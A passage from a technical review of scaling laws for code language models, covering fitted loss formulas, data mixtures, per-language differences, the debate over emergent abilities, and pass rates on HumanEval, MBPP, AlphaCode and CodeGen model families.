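L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.374 / N^0.4853 + 76.0743 / D^0.2983

Luo and colleagues do not state the unit of loss, so their floor of 0.2193 cannot be compared with StarCoder's 0.86, which also comes from a different tokenizer and different code.

They also fitted a more flexible formula called Farseer, from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*:

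L(N, D) = exp(−0.0047 · N^0.239 − 0.8188) + exp(62.8936 · N^(−0.0614) − 14.0414) · D^(−exp(−0.0209 · N^0.1943 − 0.1826))

The first term of the Farseer formula depends only on model size. In the second term, both the coefficient and the exponent of D, the amount of training data, change with model size. The exponent is about 0.35 for a model with 0.2 billion parameters and 0.19 for one with 3.2 billion. Farseer's average error on the 117 runs was 0.82 percent, compared with 1.03 percent for the 2022 formula.

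Luo and colleagues then trained three more models with one compute budget but different ratios of tokens to parameters.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Measured loss | Farseer forecast | 2022 formula forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 | 0.2593 | 0.2657 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 | 0.2535 | 0.2623 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 | 0.2558 | 0.2629 |

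Training on 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule for prose, did worse than training on 150, but only by 1.2 percent and with one run at each ratio. Farseer's predictions were always within about 1 percent of the measured loss, while the 2022 Chinchilla formula always predicted too high a loss, by up to 3.5 percent. These tests extrapolated only a short way, to about twice the compute of the largest run used in the fit. The Delphi tests on general text extrapolated by up to 333 times.

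Under the 2022 formula, code models need so much data because the loss from limited data shrinks more slowly, with an exponent of 0.30, than the loss from limited model size, with an exponent of 0.49. For the middle model in the table, the data term is 0.028 and the size term is 0.015. With ten times the compute, the best model under this formula has 2.4 times the parameters and 4.2 times the tokens, compared with about 3.2 times each under the original advice for prose. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow gain from data to repetition in code, since a model soon learns the common patterns and then needs a great deal of ordinary code to learn anything new.

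Other evidence suggests that code needs more data than prose, but by a smaller and less certain margin. At 10^21 operations, the rounded constants that Brandfonbrener and colleagues published for the 2022 formula imply roughly 30 tokens per parameter for code and 15 for web text. Their other formula implies about 14 and 10, a gap that rounding alone could explain. The fit by Luo and colleagues implies about 130 for code at the same compute. At 6 × 10^18 operations, *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) reports that the best model size was larger for knowledge questions than for code. But adding code to the training mix raised the best model size for code, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends partly on the mix.

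The prose results in Luo and colleagues' comparison appear to come from Li and colleagues' models, which were trained on a mix of web text, mathematics and code rather than prose alone. The best ratio for those models also rose with compute, so a rising ratio isn't unique to code.

The two formulas differ most for very large models. The 2022 formula has a lower limit of 0.2193, while Farseer's is practically zero. For a trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, far beyond any of these runs, the published constants give a loss of about 0.225 with the 2022 formula and 0.074 with Farseer. Luo and colleagues defend a limit near zero by arguing that almost every 4,095-token stretch in a finite corpus occurs only once, so within that corpus the preceding tokens fully determine the next one. That argument applies to a corpus the model could memorize, but not to new code, which can continue in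 more than one way.

### Adding prose to the training data

Developers often train coding models on prose as well, partly because good code is scarce. Luo and colleagues repeated all 117 runs with 70 percent code and 30 percent prose, and again with the proportions reversed. They compared models trained on equal numbers of code tokens, so the mixed models had trained on more tokens in total.

Even with that advantage, the mixtures did worse than pure code at 0.94 billion parameters, whatever the amount of data. According to the fitted curves, prose helps much smaller models when code is limited. At 31.6 million parameters, the 70 percent mixture does better than pure code until there are almost 300 code tokens per parameter. But the smallest model in the experiment had 200 million parameters, so this part of the result is an extrapolation.

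Training on prose alone is a poor way to lower loss on code. Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured loss on code from StarCoder for models trained on web text from FineWeb, and found that as the loss on web text kept falling, the loss on code fell by less and less. A forecast of loss on general text is therefore enough to forecast loss on code only if the training mix stays the same.

### Differences between programming languages

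Programming languages differ a good deal from one another. In another paper called *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on one language each. The models covered seven languages, ten sizes from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, and six amounts of data from 2 to 64 billion tokens. Including their other experiments, they did more than 1,000 runs, with up to 14 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. They fitted the 2022 formula separately for each language.

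Python had the largest exponents for both model size and data, so its reducible loss shrank fastest as either grew. Rust's exponents were notably smaller. C# had the lowest irreducible loss, followed by Java and Rust, which were about equal, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Yang and colleagues attribute this order to how much freedom each language gives the programmer. C# requires declared types and has consistent naming conventions, while Python allows many styles and does not require types. Wordiness could also explain part of the difference, since required declarations add predictable tokens that lower the average loss.

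Yang and colleagues conclude that more data helps code more than larger models do, and their results conflict with those of Luo and colleagues on the relative value of size and data. For their recommended mix of languages, Yang and colleagues report a data exponent of 0.69 and a size exponent of 0.22, fitted to a combination of losses on code generation and translation. Luo and colleagues report a data exponent of 0.30 and a size exponent of 0.49. With a high data exponent, the loss due to limited data falls quickly as tokens accumulate, after which extra compute is better spent on parameters. With ten times the compute, the exponents from Yang and colleagues imply 5.7 times the parameters and only 1.7 times the tokens, while those from Luo and colleagues imply nearly the reverse. The two studies use different losses and training data, so neither pair of exponents can be assumed to hold for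 code in general.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether adding a second programming language lowers loss on the first. For each pair, they compared a model trained twice on the same 64 billion tokens of the first language with one trained once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of the second. Six of the seven languages generally benefited. The largest gain was for Java combined with C#, where they report a loss of 0.718, against 0.903 for repeated Java. The exception was Python, whose loss fell by 0.010 when combined with Java but rose by 0.007 to 0.021 with each of the other five languages. Some of these figures do not match the paper's table, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

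### What the researchers measured beyond loss

Luo and colleagues measured only loss. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws Behind Code Understanding Model*, also measured performance on coding tasks, using a different kind of model, which fills in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Test error fell roughly as a power law as the models grew from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, though more slowly above 354 million. After fine-tuning, larger models were also better at searching for code and spotting duplicate functions, but those gains did not follow the same power law.

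Yang and colleagues did test generated programs, using MultiPL-E, which translates Python benchmark problems into other languages. They trained models of several sizes on the same trillion tokens, 90 percent of which were code. The table gives pass@1 percentages for models trained on shuffled files.

| Language | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
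| Python | 14.02 | 19.51 | 21.95 | 34.15 |
| Java | 1.90 | 5.70 | 6.96 | 14.56 |
| JavaScript | 7.45 | 21.74 | 24.22 | 36.02 |
| TypeScript | 15.72 | 22.64 | 29.56 | 40.25 |
| C# | 10.13 | 15.19 | 25.32 | 37.34 |
| Average | 9.84 | 16.96 | 21.60 | 32.46 |

Every language improved with each increase in model size. Across languages, though, irreducible loss did not predict the pass rate. Java had one of the lowest irreducible losses and by far the lowest pass rates, while Python had the highest irreducible loss and a pass rate more than twice Java's at 7 billion parameters.

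The arrangement of the training data also mattered. When Yang and colleagues placed each program next to its translation in another language, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.56 to 32.28 percent on Java and fell from 34.15 to 26.22 percent on Python. The average rose only slightly, from 32.46 to 33.79 percent. They did not fit a curve from loss to pass rate, and four model sizes would be too few to test one.

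## Why a smooth fall in loss can produce a jump, a slope or a plateau in pass rate

Pretraining loss is an average over tokens, while a program passes or fails as a whole. To write a working program, a model has to get many tokens right in a row, so small changes in the probability of each one compound. The same steady fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in pass rate, a gradual rise or no visible change, depending on the problems in the benchmark and which tokens the model gets better at predicting.

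### A program as a chain of tokens

Suppose a problem has only one correct program, L tokens long, and a model gives each correct token probability q. The model then writes the whole program correctly with probability q^L.

| q | Loss per token (nats) | Success, L = 10 | Success, L = 100 | Success, L = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.00002% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 82% | 13% | 0.2% |
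| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 95% | 61% | 22% |

From the first row to the last, q rises by only 4.5 percentage points, but the model's success rate on a 100-token program rises from about one in 170 attempts to three in five.

The loss per token is −ln q, so the chance of success is also e^(−total loss), where the total is summed over all L tokens. Halving the loss therefore raises the chance of success to its square root. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will succeed once in 100 after one halving, once in 10 after two, and 32, 56 and 75 percent of the time after three, four and five. On a chart with a linear percentage axis, the first halving is barely visible, although it multiplies the chance of success by 100.

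Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, combined this calculation with a scaling law. If the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, then

success = exp(−L · (N / c)^(−a))

where a and c are positive constants. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, derived a curve of the same shape for pass rates. They assumed that the irreducible loss on each token of the answer is close to zero and that the loss on every token falls at the same rate. Under this formula, −ln(success) is a power law. A pass rate that stays near zero and then climbs steeply can therefore follow a simple and predictable curve.

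### Harmless tokens and decisive ones

Real programming problems have many correct solutions. Suppose a model always writes a working 100-token function but chooses three variable names at random, each from four equally good options. The gold reference, the correct solution supplied with the problem, uses one set of these names. The model gives that text a probability of (1/4)^3, or about 1.6 percent, although the model's pass rate is 100 percent.

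Suppose a second model always uses the reference's names but has to choose three boundary conditions, such as `<` or `<=`, and gets each one right a quarter of the time. It gives the reference the same probability as the first model does, so its loss on the reference is also 0.042 nats per token, but its pass rate is only 1.6 percent. The loss does not show whether a model is unsure about choices that affect correctness.

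Hu and colleagues give this variety of solutions as one reason why researchers generally cannot calculate a pass rate from the probability of the reference solution. Another is that different token sequences can produce the same text. In GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, at least three sequences produce "123". On HumanEval, Hu and colleagues found that the loss on a problem's reference solution did not determine the pass rate on that problem, though the two were statistically related across many problems.

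Averaging loss over a large body of text hides even more, because two models can have the same average loss but distribute their errors differently across tokens. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast a model's scores on 66 tasks from its earlier scores and its probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens. A version that received only average probabilities forecast less accurately on all ten of the question-answering and reasoning tests reported separately. This shows that averaging can discard useful information, but not how much that information matters for code.

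The chain calculation also treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Errors tend to cluster. Suppose a model finds the right approach on half of its attempts and gets every token right, while on the other half q is 0.98. The average q is 0.99, so the simple formula gives a 37 percent chance of success with 100 tokens, but the true figure is 57 percent. For a given average q, this kind of clustering always raises the chance of success, because q^L is a convex function of q.

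Sampling temperature also affects the pass rate. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a program has 100 tokens that must all be correct, and at each one the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and a single wrong alternative the rest. At a temperature of 1, the program succeeds 0.003 percent of the time. At 0.2, the probability of each correct token rises to 0.99998, and the program succeeds 99.8 percent of the time.

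A low temperature helps only where the model already favors the right token. If the correct token has a probability of 0.4 and the only alternative has 0.6, a temperature of 0.2 lowers the chance of choosing the correct token to 0.12. If the correct token has 0.6 instead, that chance rises to 0.88. A modest change in the probability of one decisive token can therefore change the pass rate greatly, even in a short program.

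### From one problem to a whole benchmark

A benchmark score averages the pass rates of many problems, so the shape of its curve as scale grows depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty. If D is a model's total loss on the tokens that decide whether its program for a problem works, its pass rate on that problem is e^(−D). In the invented example below, five problems start with D values from 1 to 256, and each D halves whenever scale grows tenfold. This is a power law with an exponent of 0.30, close to the exponent of the data term in Luo and colleagues' formula for loss on code.

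| Scale | D = 1 at the start | D = 4 | D = 16 | D = 64 | D = 256 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 10 | 61% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 78% | 37% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 61% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 78% | 37% | 2% | 0% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 88% | 61% | 14% | 0% | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 94% | 78% | 37% | 2% | 62% |

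The average rises by 7 to 10 points at every step because harder problems start to become solvable as easier ones approach their limit. If all the problems were like the middle one, the average would match that column instead, staying at about zero for the first two scales, then reaching 2 percent at the third and 61 percent at the sixth.

This may partly explain why some early examples of sudden improvement came from arithmetic. Three-digit additions are all about equally hard. The problems in a programming benchmark usually vary much more in difficulty. For instance, Chen and colleagues' three example problems from HumanEval have D values of 0.1, 1.8 and 5.3 under the same model.

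The mix of problems can also produce a plateau in the middle. Suppose half of the problems start with a D of 1 and the other half with a D of 1,024. The average is 47 percent after four tenfold increases in scale, only 51 percent after eight, and 68 percent after ten. The model keeps improving at the same rate during the flat stretch, but it already solves nearly all the easy problems and still fails nearly all the hard ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes a different way to get a flat average, in which scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions and cancel out.

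The average can also give a misleading exponent. In the table, each tenfold increase in scale halves −ln(pass rate) on every problem, but reduces −ln(average pass rate) by only about a quarter. A curve fitted to the benchmark score would therefore have an exponent of about 0.12 instead of 0.30, and that exponent would reflect the spread of difficulty as much as the model's rate of improvement. Hu, Liu and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each problem for this reason. They found that problems differ in their starting point and speed of improvement, and that a few do not follow the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise recommends separating tasks by difficulty before concluding that an ability has appeared suddenly.

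### Flat stretches at the bottom and the top

A score of zero may only mean that researchers drew too few samples. If a model has a pass rate of 0.1 percent on every one of HumanEval's 164 problems and writes one program for each, it has an 85 percent chance of solving none of them.

If four successive models have pass rates of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, they will solve 0.02, 0.16, 1.6 and 16 problems on average. A typical chart would show the first two models solving none, the third solving one or two, and the fourth jumping to 16, although the pass rate rose tenfold each time. With 200 programs per problem, the weakest model would produce about three that pass, enough to show that its pass rate is not zero. Sampling more programs per problem makes it possible to measure still lower pass rates.

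A score near zero can establish very little, as a study of software engineering tasks shows. In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) tested four CodeGen models with 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters. They used 100 cases each of fixing bugs, translating code between programming languages and describing code changes. They fitted a straight line to the scores and counted an ability as emergent if the scores deviated from the line by more than 0.10 on average.

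In O'Brien and colleagues' worked example, the four models exactly matched the reference bug fix in 0, 0, 0 and 1 percent of cases, which the researchers classed as not emergent. Scores between 0 and 0.01 cannot deviate from a best-fitting line by 0.10, whatever their pattern. A single success in 100 cases could reflect either steady or sudden improvement. The researchers also used text-similarity scores, and found no evidence of emergence on any of the three tasks. None of their measures involved running the code, so the results are weak evidence about pass rates.

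A pass rate near 100 percent has less room to rise. In the last three rows of the table above, the loss on the decisive tokens of the easiest problem falls by three quarters, but the pass rate rises only from 94 to 98 percent. On a benchmark where every problem is at this stage, the score will look flat even if the model's loss is falling as fast as before.

Faulty tests can also keep the maximum score below 100 percent, and so can vague problem descriptions, such as some in the original MBPP. Loss can keep falling after the pass rate stops rising, because a model can get better at predicting comments and variable names that have no effect on whether a program works.

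### The dispute over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The score stays close to random up to some scale and then rises well above random. They argue that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of published examples of tasks on which performance jumped once models reached a certain size. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest, with 70 to 280 billion, did much better. Few of the examples involved programming. In BIG-Bench,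 a collection of more than 200 tasks, computer code was one of the categories in which a large share of tasks were still beyond every model tested.

The scale at which an ability appears varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, while PaLM scored above chance with only 62 billion. They suggest that better training data and differences in architecture could explain this.

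Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the choice of metric causes many of these jumps. They noted that a metric requiring every token of an answer to be correct turns a smooth improvement per token into a steep curve, as in the chain calculation. They then tested this explanation in several ways:

- **Partial credit.** They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size on longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would need changing, the improvement looked smooth.
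- **More test problems.** With enough arithmetic problems, every model scored above chance, including those that had appeared unable to do the task. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.
- **Where the jumps occur.** More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under one of two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy. Both are all-or-nothing.
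- **Artificial jumps.** They produced similar jumps in image models, for example by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly.

A well-known example of a jump fits this explanation fairly well. Berti and colleagues describe results for three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 percent, one with 13 billion scored 8 percent and one with 175 billion scored 80 percent. If −ln(accuracy) follows a power law, the first two scores imply about 72 percent for the largest model. The 1 percent score is rounded, so the forecast could be anywhere from 63 to 81 percent. This calculation was made with hindsight from only two points and works only if the formula is right, but it shows that a rise from 8 to 80 percent need not involve a sudden change in the model.

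Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved with scale while scores stayed near random, which supports the metric explanation. But on three tasks that required generated text, scores still jumped under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this with simulations in which BLEU and ROUGE also fall sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly, so these metrics can create a jump themselves.

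Wei and colleagues also found that, on the three generation tasks where they plotted loss, the loss had an "elbow", or change in slope, at the scale where scores began to rise. This is harder to attribute to the metric. The chain calculation assumes a smooth loss, so it cannot explain the elbow.

Berti and colleagues object that a smoother metric can measure the wrong thing. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also criticize a chart in the 2023 paper for using a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported abilities were mirages, not that language models can never acquire an ability suddenly.

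### Thresholds in pretraining loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them at many points during training. On all 12 test sets, models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss.

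On eight of the test sets, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, the math word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Scores on these stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

Du and colleagues then scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Both metrics still showed the threshold.

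This conflicts with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice scores disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues reply that an improving Brier score does not always mean that a model is learning the task. With four options, a model that always gives the first a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 1.5. One that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores better, at 0.75, but is no better at identifying the right answer. They argue that only scores below 0.75 show real progress, and that on the four LaMDA tasks, probably only the largest model had scored below the equivalent threshold.

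On multiple-choice tests, accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). If the probabilities a model gives to the right answer and to plausible wrong ones rise equally, its accuracy does not change. Wei and colleagues saw this on three multiple-choice tasks. The probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together at first, and accuracy rose substantially at the scale where they separated.

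MMLU is multiple choice, whereas code generation has no short list of options and no comparable score for random guessing, so a threshold on MMLU is only indirect evidence about pass rates on code. The two GSM8K tests are closer to code generation because the model has to write out a solution, but Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match. The chain calculation could explain those thresholds. None of the 12 test sets involved programming, and the loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to models with the same training text and tokenizer.

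### Abrupt learning beneath a smooth average

A model's pretraining loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns particular skills suddenly. Suppose a model abruptly learns something that lowers the loss by 1 nat on one token in every 10,000. Its average loss falls by 0.0001 nats, which is too little to see on a normal loss curve. If solving a group of programming problems depends on that token, the pass rate on those problems may jump. Thousands of such drops at different times would add up to a smooth loss curve. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a theory of this kind as a possible source of genuine emergence. In that theory, models learn discrete subtasks, and larger models have the capacity to learn more of them.

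Recent experiments provide some evidence of sudden learning. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained populations of small transformers on tasks such as addition and tested them on longer problems than those in training. According to Berti and colleagues, the 200 to 250 models at each size differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models split into one group that did well and another that did poorly, with few in between.

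A chart with one model at each size could therefore show a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds. The probability of a model being in the successful group increased gradually with size, so the average over many seeds is predictable. That is of limited help to a developer who can afford only one large training run. Berti and colleagues report that a related experiment with MMLU questions produced separate clusters of models even under a continuous metric.

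*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar effect during training. It covers Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Some abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned the attention patterns they required. An attention pattern determines which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. In code, for example, a model might need to look back to the line where a variable received its value.

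Hu, Liu and colleagues looked for unusually fast improvement with a method that could detect success rates of about 1 in 100,000. HumanEval pass rates followed the chain formula closely for models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. But on five of eight tasks that required models to continue unusual patterns, performance improved faster and faster relative to the formula, which they call "accelerated emergence".

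They also proved that a long series of steps cannot by itself explain that acceleration. If success at each step follows the formula, the easy steps improve quickly at first, but the hardest step eventually limits progress, so overall improvement slows relative to the formula. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving the same task, and that a mechanism that improves faster with scale can take over from another. This idea fitted their data, but they did not examine the models' internal workings to confirm it.

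Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 5,000 models from public leaderboards that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. However, those models came from many families with different training methods. If each family improved suddenly but at a different size, the combined curve would still be gradual. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps.

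### Partial credit and the measure that matters

Researchers who want a smoother measure for code can count the tests that a program passes. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses AvgPassRatio, the share of tests passed, averaged over all problems. Unlike pass@1, it distinguishes a program that fails one test from one that fails them all.

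But a program that passes more tests is not always closer to being correct. In the HumanEval problem about prime numbers, a function that always returns false would pass every test in which the number is not prime, so it could get a fairly high partial score without doing anything useful. A programmer also could not tell from a smooth curve of such scores how often the model's code will work. Hu, Liu and colleagues make the same objection to smoother metrics in general, because these metrics do not explain a sudden rise in the score people care about.

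Each program either passes or fails, but the underlying pass rate on a problem can take any value between 0 and 1, and researchers can measure it more precisely by drawing more samples. If the loss on the decisive tokens falls smoothly, −ln(pass rate) on that problem will fall smoothly too. Researchers could then forecast a jump from smaller models, as long as they draw enough samples to see those models succeed occasionally. If a larger model learns a decisive step abruptly, researchers may be unable to forecast the jump from smaller models with any metric.

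## What code benchmarks showed as models grew, and how much was noise

Several research groups have each trained a family of models with the same recipe but different sizes, then run the programs the models wrote against tests. Pass rates rose with size in every family, mostly without jumps, as expected when a benchmark averages over easy and hard problems. But pass rates are much less precise than measurements of loss. Most code benchmarks have only a few hundred problems, some tests accept wrong programs, and a model may have trained on the answers. On a small benchmark, such errors can be as large as the gain from doubling a model's size.

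### Loss and pass rates in the Codex models

Chen and colleagues measured both loss and pass rates on one set of models. They took GPT models of eight sizes and trained each on 100 billion tokens of Python from GitHub. Loss on held-out Python then followed a power law in N, the number of parameters without embeddings:

L(N) = (N / 5.92 × 10^7)^(−0.13)

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowers this loss by 26 percent. The law describes loss after further training on code, not the original pretraining loss on general text. Models that started from GPT learned faster but ended up no better than models trained from scratch, so the earlier pretraining seems to have mattered little.

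The table sets the formula's losses beside the measured HumanEval scores.

| Parameters | Loss from the formula | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1.23 | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 25 million | 1.12 | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| 42 million | 1.05 | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 85 million | 0.95 | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 0.81 | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| 679 million | 0.73 | 16.2% | 41.0% |
| 2.5 billion | 0.61 | 21.4% | 59.5% |
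| 12 billion | 0.50 | 28.8% | 72.3% |

Both scores rise with each increase in model size. Above 85 million parameters, pass@1 gains roughly 9 to 11 points for each tenfold increase. Chen and colleagues describe both curves as sigmoid (S-shaped) in the logarithm of model size.

On the simplest S-curve, which runs from 0 to 100 percent, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The pass@100 scores come fairly close to this, with a factor of about 3.8 below 85 million parameters and 2.8 above. For pass@1, the factor drops from 5.7 to 2.0. An S-curve for pass@1 would need a ceiling well below 100 percent or a different shape, and eight models are too few to tell which. A forecast for a much larger model would depend heavily on which curve is used.

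The curve also applies only to the Codex family. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters and no extra training on code solved none of the problems. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training text was 8 percent GitHub code, scored 11.6 percent, slightly below the 300-million-parameter Codex model.

Chen and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter models on artificial problems that chained simple text edits, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each additional edit cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, as we would expect if a program works only when every part of it is right.

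"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports results for Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on standalone functions. A single sample solved 37.7 percent of the problems. Drawing 100 programs per problem and keeping the one with the highest average log probability per token solved 44.5 percent, while using the tests to choose solved 77.5 percent. A model's probabilities therefore give some information about which of its programs work, but much less than running the programs does.

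### MBPP from 244 million to 137 billion parameters

Austin and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes, using models trained on very little code. The training text came from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, and pages that mixed code with text supplied less than 1 percent of the tokens. Each model wrote 80 programs for each of 500 MBPP problems.

The share of problems for which at least one of 80 generated programs worked rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, to about 60 percent for the largest model. The share of all programs that worked rose less regularly and reached only about 17 percent, and many of the solved problems had just one or two working programs.

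The type of mistake changed with size too. Even the smallest models wrote valid Python about 80 percent of the time. For the largest, more than 63 percent of failures were programs that ran but gave wrong answers. Larger models could still improve, mainly on program logic, which may account for only a small part of a program's tokens.

The score depended strongly on the prompt. The 137-billion-parameter model solved 43 percent of the problems with no worked examples in the prompt and 59 percent with two. One set of examples led to 60 percent and many others to far less, although the model and its pretraining loss were the same throughout. Scores are therefore comparable across model sizes only if the prompt is fixed, and even then a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

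### Contest problems and a loss that rose

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes DeepMind models with about 300 million to 41 billion parameters. DeepMind pretrained them on GitHub code, then fine-tuned them on CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems and solutions. The main score was the share of problems solved when the system could submit only ten programs, chosen from a much larger set of samples. This score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

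With a million samples per problem, the second-largest model, with 9 billion parameters, solved 30.1 percent of the 117 validation problems, and the largest, with 41 billion, solved 31.8 percent, a difference of about two problems. DeepMind had also stopped training the larger model early, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much size helps.

AlphaCode showed the same contrast between two scores that Austin and colleagues found. The table gives results on the example tests printed with each problem. These are easier to pass than the hidden tests.

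| Parameters | Problems where at least one program passed | Average share of programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 82.1% | 0.39% |
| 1 billion | 87.2% | 0.59% |
| 3 billion | 87.2% | 0.49% |
| 9 billion | 89.7% | 0.76% |
| 41 billion | 92.3% | 0.73% |

The middle column never falls, but the right-hand column falls twice. A likely reason is that a few easy problems dominate the average share, so a small change on those problems can hide improvement on the rest. The falls cannot be due to too few samples, because each model wrote a million programs per problem.

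In an early fine-tuning run of AlphaCode's 1-billion-parameter model, loss on the validation solutions began to rise after about 50,000 steps. Researchers normally take this as a sign of overfitting and stop training, but the share of problems solved kept improving well past that point.

According to DeepMind, the model moved probability away from unusual solutions and toward typical ones. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions in the validation set, and the model gives one a probability of 10 percent and the other 1 percent. After more training, it gives them 20 percent and 0.01 percent. The average negative log probability rises from 3.45 to 5.41 because the second solution has become so unlikely. But the chance that a single attempt produces one of the two solutions also rises, from 11 to 20 percent.

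DeepMind offered this as a hypothesis and left a full investigation to later work. The evidence does show that the solve rate can rise without a lower loss on correct solutions. But it comes from fine-tuning on a small dataset, where a model can overfit, so it does not show that pretraining loss is misleading in the same way.

### The same sizes with different data

Results for a third family, Salesforce's CodeGen models, separate the effect of size from the effect of data. Salesforce trained models of four sizes on a broad collection of mostly English text, then on several programming languages, then on Python alone, and saved each model after every stage. *CodeGen* (2022) reports their pass@1 on MBPP.

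| Parameters | After general text | After several programming languages | After Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| 2.7 billion | 5.3% | 18.1% | 27.3% |
| 6.1 billion | 8.2% | 18.4% | 32.5% |
| 16.1 billion | 10.9% | 20.9% | 35.3% |

Scores rise with model size in every column, but the smallest model after Python training scores higher than the largest one after general text, which has 46 times as many parameters. Someone who saw only the middle column might conclude that extra size had stopped helping, because scores barely rise between 2.7 and 6.1 billion parameters. After the Python stage, the larger of those two models scores 5.2 points higher.

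### Is the HumanEval plateau real?

A more recent family of models shows how to check a plateau. In *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained models of six sizes on the same 42 billion tokens of Python, making the layers wider but keeping their number fixed. The paper is mainly about a method that passes several altered copies of the input through one model, but the table shows the plain models they also trained at each size. The loss is final training loss, which should be close to held-out loss because no data was repeated.

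| Parameters | Loss | HumanEval | Problems solved out of 164 | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.172 | 12.8% | 21 | 27.8% |
| 0.7 billion | 1.150 | 15.9% | 26 | 30.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 1.113 | 17.7% | 29 | 31.5% |
| 1.6 billion | 1.082 | 18.3% | 30 | 36.0% |
| 2.8 billion | 1.045 | 18.3% | 30 | 40.5% |
| 4.4 billion | 1.021 | 19.5% | 32 | 45.8% |

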